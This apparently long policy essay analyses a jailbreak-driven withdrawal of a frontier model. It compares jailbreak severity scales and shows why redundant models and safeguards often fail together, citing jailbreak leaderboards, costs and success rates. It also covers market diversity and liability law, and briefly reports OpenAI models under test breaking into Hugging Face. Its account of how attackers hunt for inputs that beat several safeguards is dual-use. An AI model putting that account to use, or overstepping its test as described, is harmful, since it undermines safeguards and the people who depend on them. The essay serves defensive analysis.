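Forbidden help does the same harm whether attackers get it through one product or a thousand, so F doesn't grow with N, but the cost of withdrawal does. If 1,000 products would each lose $500 a day, switching off the model is justified only if the forbidden help does more than $500,000 of extra harm a day. With 10,000 products, the threshold rises to $5 million. Wide use therefore weakens the case for withdrawal when the danger is forbidden help, as it was with Fable 5.

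When the danger is theft from the products themselves, F is zero and N cancels out, so the provider should withdraw the model if the average product would lose more to theft than to the outage. If thieves are draining money through two hundred refund agents, theft may well be the larger loss, and the agents' makers would probably want the model withdrawn.

These comparisons leave out ways that joint losses grow faster than the number of products, which could affect either side. They also treat withdrawal as all or nothing. Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a cybersecurity block leaves an airline's assistant running. If Anthropic had been able to deploy a crude version of that block on June 12, it could have stopped most of the feared harm at a small fraction of the cost of withdrawal. The official's account suggests that the government no longer trusted the company enough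 for this. The order would not have allowed it anyway, because it restricted who could use the model rather than what they could do with it.

The inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of F, and Anthropic and the government evidently had very different estimates. On June 30, Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

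### Three ways to grade a jailbreak

Security staff grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Several groups have tried to grade jailbreaks in a similar way.

Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks after Fable 5's return. It is developing the scale with Glasswing partners that include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the whole affair. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

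- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, graders rate it CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level, which graders can raise if, for example, the jailbreak has no near-term fix or reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software.

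Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense if the grade is meant to measure what one more jailbreak adds. But as freely available models improve, the grades of many jailbreaks will fall even though attackers are becoming more capable.

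The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members share information about jailbreaks, proposed its own scale in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that considers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria are close to the first three in Anthropic's draft.

0DIN, the company that pays for jailbreaks, uses a different approach in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The score runs from 0 to 10:

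score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3Q)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of tested models it works on. R is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, or zero if it can't be redirected from one subject to another. Q is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers averaging 80% quality, scores 6.95.

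Amazon's jailbreak shows how differently the three scales work. On Anthropic's evidence, its capability gain is zero, so it is CJS-0. For 0DIN's score, suppose it breaks one model out of 31 and one vendor out of five, can't be redirected, and gives answers of 80% quality. The score is then 10 × (0.05 + 0.005 + 0 + 0.24), or about 2.9. The quality figure is a guess, and 0DIN's five standard tests cover drugs, chemical and biological weapons and copyright, but not cybersecurity. The table also shows what would happen if the facts were different:

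| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's criteria | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can do the same | CJS-0 | Low capability gain, narrow scope | 2.9 |
| It finds vulnerabilities that no other model can | Higher, by an amount that depends on all four axes | High capability gain, narrow scope | 2.9 |
| Weaker models can do the same, but it works on every vendor's models | CJS-0 | Probably no change | 6.4 |

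The second row is roughly what the government may have feared. Anthropic's draft would reflect that concern, but 0DIN's score would not, because it measures how good the answers are without comparing them with what other tools provide. In the third row, 0DIN's score more than doubles, while Anthropic's grade stays at zero.

None of these scales would necessarily have ended the argument in June. Under Anthropic's draft, most of the dispute would have been about one number, the capability gain, which both sides could at least have tested. But providers currently make such judgments about their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that labs contest the severity of outsiders' findings and set their own timetables for fixes, even when the outsider is an established testing organisation. A scale is more useful if someone other than the provider applies it, and CAISI is an obvious candidate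 because it can test and compare several companies' models.

### Should a grade count the products?

None of the published criteria measures how many products depend on the jailbroken model. Anthropic's breadth axis counts offensive tasks and kinds of target, and "scope" in the Frontier Model Forum's proposal most naturally means the same thing. 0DIN comes closest because it counts vendors and models and gives vendors more weight than models, but it counts every vendor equally.

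Suppose a market has five vendors with one model each. The largest vendor's model is in 800 of 1,000 products, and each of the others is in 50. Jailbreak A works only on the largest vendor's model, and jailbreak B works on the other four. If both work on every subject with answers of 80% quality, A scores 6.2 and B scores 8.6, although A exposes 800 products and B only 200. Replacing V and M with the share of products exposed would give A 8.6 and B 6.2.

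0DIN already rejects jailbreaks that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it considers those models too likely to break their own rules. This policy accounts for how easy a model is to break but not for how widely companies use it.

Anthropic's draft has a different problem, which is that it could give a low grade to a serious attack on a product. A thief who jailbreaks two hundred refund agents learns nothing about hacking and gains only the agents' authority to issue refunds. The capability gain could therefore be zero, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0 however much money the thief stole. Anthropic also puts fraud outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. Its scale is designed for attackers who want help that the model is supposed to refuse, so a jailbreak with a low grade could still do serious harm to a company whose own product is the target.

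Adding the number of dependent products to a jailbreak's grade would combine two quantities that can call for opposite decisions. A high capability gain is a reason to withdraw a model quickly, while a large number of dependent products makes withdrawal more disruptive. When the danger is that the model gives help it should refuse, the number of products also adds almost nothing to the harm from leaving the model on. A regulator who saw only the combined score might switch off a widely used model because many people depended on it.

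In ordinary software security, a CVSS base score describes a flaw without counting the computers that have it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps each organisation decide how to respond to a flaw given its own circumstances. Jailbreak grades could work similarly, with one score for the jailbreak and a separate estimate of exposure.

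The exposure estimate should include the share of products on the affected models, how many of those products can move money or open private records, and how long each group will probably wait for a fix. It should also include how many products have a working substitute for the model, since that largely determines how disruptive a withdrawal would be. The estimate would change as fixes spread, even though the jailbreak's grade stayed the same. A provider could estimate some of this for a hosted model from its customer records, but it would need product makers to report what their agents are allowed to do and what they could switch to.

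## Using several models or several kinds of safeguard

The withdrawal of Fable 5 posed little risk to companies that could switch to another model. A second model is less certain to protect against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak may work on both. Engineers ran into a similar problem decades ago, when they tried to make software more reliable by writing several versions of the same program.

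### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification. All N versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Because N versions cost about N times as much as one, the idea mostly interested people who build safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the idea again.

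The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program. The program decides whether radar signals come from a threatening object and, if so, launches an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests.

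Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than chance would explain, and on some tests eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, so professionals might have done better. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised the experiment, which the two researchers defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the main result seems to have held up. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure.

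### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Let d(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write to a specification that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

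P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 30% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on anything else. Programs are then right 99.7% of the time on average. Two programs chosen at random would both fail on an average of 900 inputs in a million, compared with 9 if their failures were independent.

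A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on each hard input, a single program gets such an input wrong 60% of the time, while a vote among three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Adding more programs pushes the vote's failure rate towards 100%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs written by deliberately different methods. With two methods A and B, the covariance of their difficulties takes the place of the variance:

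P(both fail) = (average of d_A)(average of d_B) + covariance of d_A and d_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent programs would. Diversity therefore helps only if different inputs are hard for each system, which having different makers doesn't guarantee.

The same formula applies to safeguards if x is a jailbreak and d(x) is the share of safeguards it gets past. Safeguards trained on similar jailbreaks will probably be vulnerable to the same new ones. Ghanem lists six things two AI systems can share, including training data, model lineage, safety training and the method of checking. Systems from different companies have separate safety training and partly separate lineage, but their training data usually still overlaps.

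Attackers make the problem worse. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker looks for the hard ones. In the example where each safeguard fails on 30% of hard inputs, someone who tries only those inputs needs about three tries, on average, to get past one safeguard and about 11 to get past two. The second safeguard is worth having, but it multiplies the number of tries by only about three, whereas its 0.3% failure rate on ordinary traffic would suggest a factor of more than 300.

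Testing can't fully settle whether two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a joint failure. Even that would be weak evidence about jailbreaks, since the test inputs would not come from people trying to jailbreak the systems.

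### A backup model or a second opinion

A product maker can combine two models in opposite ways. In a backup design, the second model takes over when the main model is unavailable. In a second-opinion design, both models must approve an action before the product carries it out.

Suppose each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, gives way to 10% of the jailbreaks that attackers try, and wrongly refuses 10% of honest requests. If the two models fail independently, the designs compare as follows:

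| | One model | Main model and backup | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of service | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks that work | 10% | 10% to 19% | 1% |
| Honest requests refused | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A backup model protects against loss of service but not against jailbreaks. The 19% applies if attackers can get either model to answer, as when the product sends every refused request to the backup. Anthropic does something like this when it passes Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Passing on refused requests is reasonable if the second model is too weak to give dangerous help, but a refund agent's backup can pay out as much money as the main model. A product like that should switch models after an outage but not after a refusal.

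Keeping a backup ready means writing and testing instructions for two models, and retesting them whenever either model changes. The backup also fails if the same event makes both models unavailable, such as an outage in a cloud they share or a government restriction on both. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 around the time it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. A company that planned to use one as a backup for the other might have found neither available.

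Requiring two models to agree protects against jailbreaks but disrupts service when they disagree. It works only for decisions, such as whether to pay a refund, because two models hardly ever write the same paragraph. The product also needs a safe fallback for disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much, leaving backup procedures for flying and landing safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A refund agent could pass the case to an employee when its models disagree.

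The extra refusals from using two models are probably a bigger drawback than the added expense, at least in subjects close to dangerous ones. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks. If two systems each refused 30% of such tasks independently, a product that needed approval from both would refuse 51%. Making the systems more independent therefore blocks more honest users as well as more attackers. Ideally, the two would miss different jailbreaks but wrongly refuse the same honest requests, and there is no obvious way to build such a pair.

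If the same jailbreak works on both models, the second model adds no protection against it. The 1% in the table could then rise as high as 10%, while the extra outages and refusals would remain.

### Safeguards built apart from the model

Providers differ greatly in how much they rely on classifiers and filters outside the model. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals in biology came from the model itself, whereas the other models analysed relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. A jailbreak that gets the model to comply may therefore face few further safeguards on Grok, but on the others it still has to get past the separate moderation.

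Separate safeguards can still be built from the same model. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight classifiers that companies can run themselves, which it built from its gpt-oss models. A product maker that runs gpt-oss behind one of these classifiers therefore has two layers with a shared origin. Chang and colleagues found that models from a single pretraining run break on nearly the same prompts. But their models all did the same job, and training a model to judge text instead of answering requests may change which prompts it fails on. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much.

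Ghanem proposes a ratio for AI systems that check each other's code, and it could be adapted to test whether a model and a filter fail independently. The adapted ratio would be the share of jailbreaks the filter misses among those that beat the model, divided by the share it misses among all jailbreaks. If those shares are 20% and 5%, the ratio is 4, and the two layers together let through four times as many jailbreaks as independent layers would. A product maker could measure this with a few hundred known jailbreaks, although the result wouldn't necessarily hold for new ones.

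A filter can also be too different from the model. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on requests and answers, but warn that attackers can often get past them by disguising the text. A small filter may not understand a disguised request that a large model does. They also recommend monitors that read the model's internal signals. These are often harder to fool because they depend on the model's own understanding of what it is writing. For the same reason, they may share the model's misunderstandings, so the two kinds of safeguard complement each other.

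An extra classifier uses some computing power, adds some delay and blocks some honest requests. It doesn't keep a product running when the model is unavailable, and if the product can't answer without the classifier, it also stops when the classifier fails. Ordinary code that enforces a refund limit uses less computing power and has nothing in common with a language model, but it can only check what a programmer can define exactly, so it can't recognise a recipe for a weapon.

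### Defences that vary

Providers can also vary the safeguards around a single model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that providers keep modifying their safeguards. With such changes, a jailbreak prepared one week may fail the next.

Varying safeguards between products can limit a jailbreak more than varying them between requests. Suppose a provider has four classifiers and picks one at random for each request. A jailbreak that beats only one of the four works a quarter of the time, so someone who tries it ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider instead divides its products evenly among the classifiers and keeps those assignments fixed, the jailbreak works in only a quarter of the products, however many times someone tries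 it. This would give products on a shared model some of the variety of separate models at a small fraction of the cost.

Permanent assignment, however, requires the provider to maintain four classifiers, one of which will be the weakest. An attacker who wants forbidden help will look for a product that uses the weakest one, so the method is much better at preventing mass theft than at stopping this kind of attacker. It also fails if the provider trains all four on the same examples and they tend to miss the same jailbreaks. Frequent changes cause problems too, since product makers may see their products behave differently without warning and outside test results quickly go out of date.

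Some of this variety already exists by accident. Conley and Chang found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in longer conversations by about 45 percentage points. Two products built on that model could differ widely in how vulnerable they are to such attacks because one developer changed a setting, probably without thinking about jailbreaks.

### When the other supplier's safeguards are weak

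If products across the market use different suppliers, a jailbreak or outage at one supplier affects fewer of them. No other arrangement here limits both kinds of failure across the market, but the value of this one depends on how good the other suppliers' safeguards are.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues compared the flagship models of four providers for FAR.AI. They randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. To save money, they tested in three stages. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, then on at least half of another 24. Jailbreaks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in that field, where FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold.

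| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 from the expert | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field. Grok's defence against cyberattack requests was the cheapest to break, at $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that these costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools. They are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

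FAR.AI didn't test jailbreaks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind the UK AI Security Institute used to break GPT-5.6. It also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. These omissions are unlikely to account for the more than fiftyfold gap between the two pairs of models, but finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't mean that none exist.

The ranking may not have lasted long. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on September 1, reports that Grok 4.6 was the best model in LatchBio's test at refusing disguised and hazardous biology tasks while still doing routine work. The later Grok 4.7 ranks third in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an index from the security vendor F5. These tests measure different things from FAR.AI's, so they can't show that Grok's old weaknesses are gone, but they suggest that a supplier with weak safeguards can improve them within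 months.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers models released since then. It estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets forbidden help:

| November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting biological help after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. That is a much smaller gap than FAR.AI found between OpenAI's and Google's models in July. But a single success is far easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap has closed. In Gray Swan's public contest in July, 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

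Moving products from a strong model to a weak one can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 products use a model that attackers break in 2% of years. To reduce concentration, a regulator moves 300 of them to a model that attackers break in 50% of years. Assume the two models' breaks are independent.

| | All 1,000 on the strong model | 300 moved to the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index H | 1 | 0.58 |
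| Average number of products exposed | 20 | 164 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 179 |
| Chance that all are exposed | 2% | 1% |

The market looks less concentrated, but average exposure is eight times as high and more variable. The only gain is that total failure becomes half as likely, and even that gain may not be real. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat the best-defended model in their contest usually worked on many others, so in a year when attackers break the strong model, they are likely to break the weak one too.

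Moving fewer products to the weak model doesn't help much. The standard deviation is lowest with about 73 products there, but it only falls from 140 to 135, and average exposure nearly triples.

These numbers matter most for attacks on the products themselves, since anyone who wants forbidden help could already use the weak model directly.

### Measures that affect the whole market

A single company has little reason to choose the second-best model just for variety, so supporters of diversity often turn to governments. Many proposals respond to outages, not jailbreaks. One example is *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, after failures at companies including Microsoft and Apple. Mir blames over-reliance on a few cloud companies and calls for antitrust enforcement and interoperability requirements.

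Interoperability would let a product maker switch models without rewriting its software, which would make backups cheaper and the withdrawal of a model less disruptive. It is probably the least risky of these measures, because it doesn't force anyone onto a weaker model. But it could increase concentration by making it easier for everybody to move to whichever model is currently best. It also would not protect against jailbreaks that work on several models.

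Antitrust enforcement could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models or a large provider from buying its rivals. More independent providers would mean more separate pretraining runs and perhaps more varied safeguards, though smaller companies may have less money to spend on safeguards. Breaking up an existing provider wouldn't create variety by itself, because its successors would start with copies of the same models and might take years to develop different ones.

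Governments can also use their purchasing to encourage variety. They buy for many agencies at once, so they gain from variety in a way that a single firm does not. A purchasing rule could require suppliers to name the model under each product and keep a tested backup. It could also limit any one model's share of critical services, much as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems in 2003. Agencies might meet that limit by buying badly defended products, however. The rule would also affect only products that governments buy, unless suppliers made the same changes for everyone.

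Open-weight models protect best against withdrawal, because no provider can switch off a downloaded copy. Small companies can also build on them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. Many products could therefore use them without losing much.

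The case for open models is much weaker when the threat is jailbreaks, because fixes may never reach downloaded copies. The open market also isn't very diverse, if Menlo Ventures is right that Kimi has a large share of it. Because open models lag hosted ones by six months, help that a hosted model refuses today may be available from an open one six months later. This limits what any measure aimed only at hosted models can achieve, whether or not it promotes variety.

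### A common minimum standard

The main alternative to variety is to raise the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, published with its leaderboard, covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It requires providers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak built from a listed set of techniques reliably makes a model give such help. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that several leading providers already use, and say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

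This approach suits the problem of attackers who try one model after another until one helps them. Improving the weakest hosted model removes their easiest hosted option, whereas adding suppliers does not stop them. The approach also requires no new techniques, although the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test seem to have taken more than a year of work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests making the standard a condition of government purchasing, which would remove the main danger of a rule that favours variety.

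However, a common standard could make safeguards more alike. Knight and Leveson's students worked from one specification and struggled with the same parts of it. If every provider trains against the same 67 techniques, their safeguards may all stop those techniques but fail against the next new one. A standard that specifies the result and lets providers choose the method reduces this risk, as do tests that providers can't see in advance. FAR.AI's standard mostly specifies results, and FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks change.

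There is also little evidence to help set the right level. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. FAR.AI's standard also does not cover theft from products, so a model could pass it and still let attackers steal money through every refund agent built on that model. Nobody can enforce the standard on copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

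Even so, a minimum standard makes variety much more useful. If the weak model in the example improves so that attackers break it in 4% of years instead of 50%, moving 300 products to it raises average exposure from 20 products to only 26. If the breaks are independent, the standard deviation falls from 140 to 114, and the chance that all the products are exposed drops from 2% to less than 0.1%. A regulator who wants more variety should therefore require decent safeguards before limiting market share.

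## Liability and insurance for losses that share a cause

A government can make somebody pay when a shared model fails, and let companies choose models with that cost in mind, instead of limiting how many products may use each model. At present, a company that builds its product on the most popular model bears its own losses from a jailbreak, but not the extra losses its choice causes for everyone else using that model.

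### The cost that a product maker ignores

Suppose 600 products use a popular model that attackers break in 4% of years, while 100 use a rival that attackers break in 11%. An ordinary loss costs $100,000. As in the earlier example of scarce help, every company beyond the first 200 loses three times as much. A new product maker that doesn't know its place in the queue would add these expected losses each year:

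| | Popular model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's own loss | $9,300 | $11,000 |
| Extra loss for other companies | $2,700 | $0 |
| Total | $12,000 | $11,000 |

The newcomer saves about $1,700 a year by choosing the popular model but costs the other companies about $2,700. These figures ignore years in which attackers break both models. Charging the newcomer that $2,700 would lead it to choose the rival model instead. If attackers broke the popular model in only 3% of years, the newcomer would still add about $2,000 to the other companies' losses by joining them, but its choice would add $9,000 to combined losses, compared with $11,000 if it chose the rival. A charge would let the newcomer join in that case, whereas a cap on market share might not.

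The provider decides how much to spend on safeguards, but most of the losses from a jailbreak fall on its customers and their customers. The provider risks its reputation and whatever liability the law imposes.

### One leak at a thousand retailers

A hypothetical retailer pays a provider $60,000 a year for a hosted model. The model runs a shopping agent that can open every customer's records. A criminal jailbreaks the agent and gets it to reveal names, addresses and payment details, and the customers lose $2 million to fraud. If the same jailbreak works on the agents of 1,000 such retailers, customers lose $2 billion in all.

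The criminal ought to pay, but the police may never find the criminal or the money. Each legal rule deals differently with what is left:

| Rule | Effect of the criminal's act | Whose precautions it encourages | What the provider owes after 1,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a liability cap | Little, because the cap applies anyway | The retailer's | At most $60 million |
| Negligence | May excuse the provider, and less easily the retailer | Those of whoever was careless | Probably nothing, unless it ignored a known problem |
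| EU product liability | Doesn't reduce anyone's liability | Both companies', for the harms it covers | Nothing, because it doesn't cover a mere leak |
| Strict liability for the provider | Depends on how the law is written | Mainly the provider's | Up to $2 billion |
| Regulatory fines | Usually little | Those of whoever has the legal duty | Perhaps a fine, which customers don't receive |

Whether the law should encourage precautions by product makers or by the model's provider depends on how many products share the model. Suppose each retailer can limit its agent to the logged-in customer's records for $20,000, while the provider would have to spend $5 million on a better classifier. The limits cost less in total if fewer than 250 retailers use the model, but for 1,000 retailers they cost $20 million, four times as much as the classifier. A rule that leaves every loss with the product maker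 can therefore make sense for a model with few customers and waste money for a popular one.

The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's relative value, because a limit on access also protects against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. The law should probably make each company bear enough of the loss that it has a reason to take its own precautions.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Anthropic and other providers offer comparable terms. If the retailer compensates its customers, it can recover at most $60,000 of the $2 million, or 3%. To recover anything, it must show that the provider broke the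 contract, which is hard when the contract doesn't promise any particular performance. The same cap would limit claims over an outage such as the withdrawal of Fable 5.

Several providers cover their customers against copyright claims, so they can accept liability when they choose to. Allen notes that this protection doesn't extend to fraud or cyberattacks carried out with AI. Large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of providers sell frontier models.

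A reasonable defence of the caps is that a provider can't insure or even estimate its customers' losses. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, about a seventh of the $2 billion in the example. A rich provider could pay more from its own funds, as Anthropic agreed to do in a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A smaller one might go bankrupt, leaving customers with only part of what they were owed.

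### Negligence and the criminal in the middle

The retailer's customers never signed the provider's contract, so its liability cap doesn't bind them. They could sue either company for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

Causation is the hardest part of a liability claim when a criminal misuses the model. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law applies to AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises it as saying that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain of causation, so neither the developer nor the professional using the AI is liable. The law firm Freshfields reports that liability for foreseeable harm is more likely to fall on careless users and makers of narrow applications than on developers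 of foundation models.

The statement doesn't bind the courts, and its rule seems too simple for jailbreaks. A company would struggle to argue that jailbreaks are unforeseeable, because the UK AI Security Institute has found them in every system it tested. Courts also sometimes hold a defendant liable for a crime it had a duty to guard against, and a retailer that lets a chatbot open every customer's records has created the risk of this crime. The case against the provider is weaker because the retailer decided what the chatbot could open, but it would be much stronger if the provider had known about the jailbreak for months and done nothing.

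American cases have mostly concerned other harms. In Mobley v. Workday, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, the defendant sells the software rather than the foundation model. A more unusual case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for community defences. Allen reports that OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face had little leverage even though no outside criminal complicated the question of causation.

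Even a retailer that clearly owes its customers $2 million may be unable to pay. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that English law leaves most such disputes to contract. Under the contract, the retailer bears most of the loss.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took reasonable care. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although an update that substantially changes a model can count as a new product.

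The directive would not help the retailer's customers. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A data leak, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. Only individuals can claim, so the retailer couldn't use the directive either.

Suppose instead that the criminal made the agent delete family photographs that customers had stored with the retailer and had not backed up. The result could then be very different:

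- Customers could claim the full loss from the retailer or, if the model itself was defective, from the provider.
- Neither company could reduce its liability by blaming the criminal.
- The provider's contractual cap would have no effect on the customers' claims.

If the retailer paid, it could try to recover the money from the provider under national law, and there the contract might matter again.

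Customers would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. This could be very difficult, because testers can jailbreak nearly every model and a court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect one that resists every jailbreak. The provider could also argue that the retailer was at fault for letting the agent delete files. But a court may presume that the model was defective, or that the defect caused the loss, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely.

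Two of the directive's rules suit shared models particularly well. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, which gives a provider a reason to fix a hosted model quickly. The manufacturer isn't liable if a product's owner fails to install an update it supplied. The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts applied this to copies of a model, one successful claim could make many others much easier to win, which would help victims but could leave the provider's insurer with many claims to pay.

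The old directive led to few successful claims, and the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, whom Allen quotes, thinks the reform keeps most of the limitations that made it ineffective. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue under national law, but formally withdrew it in July 2025.

### Duties, fines and audits

European regulators could still act on the retailer's leak. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer is responsible for its customers' data, and customers have a right to compensation, separate from any fine. The provider may share responsibility if it handles the data on the retailer's behalf. Regulators ask whether each company protected the data adequately, so the criminal's involvement is a weaker defence here than in a negligence case.

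Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and give product makers the information they need to use them properly. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. A regulator can enforce these duties without proving that a breach caused any particular theft. The Act's fines, which don't go to victims, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and less for breaches of these duties.

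The Act's heavier duties along the value chain apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit. A company that puts its own name on one of these systems or substantially modifies it can take over the original provider's duties. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment delayed most of them until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. A shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk, even if it held the records of a million people.

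American states have mostly chosen reporting and auditing. Allen describes several measures:

| State | Measure | Bearing on a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Law signed in July 2026 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and obtain outside audits |
| New York | Law in force | Frontier developers must obtain outside audits |
| Connecticut | Law signed in June 2026 | Licensed verifiers can check AI systems from July 2027, and their findings count as evidence in lawsuits |
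| Ohio | Bill in committee as of August 2026 | Verified systems would gain a presumption against liability |
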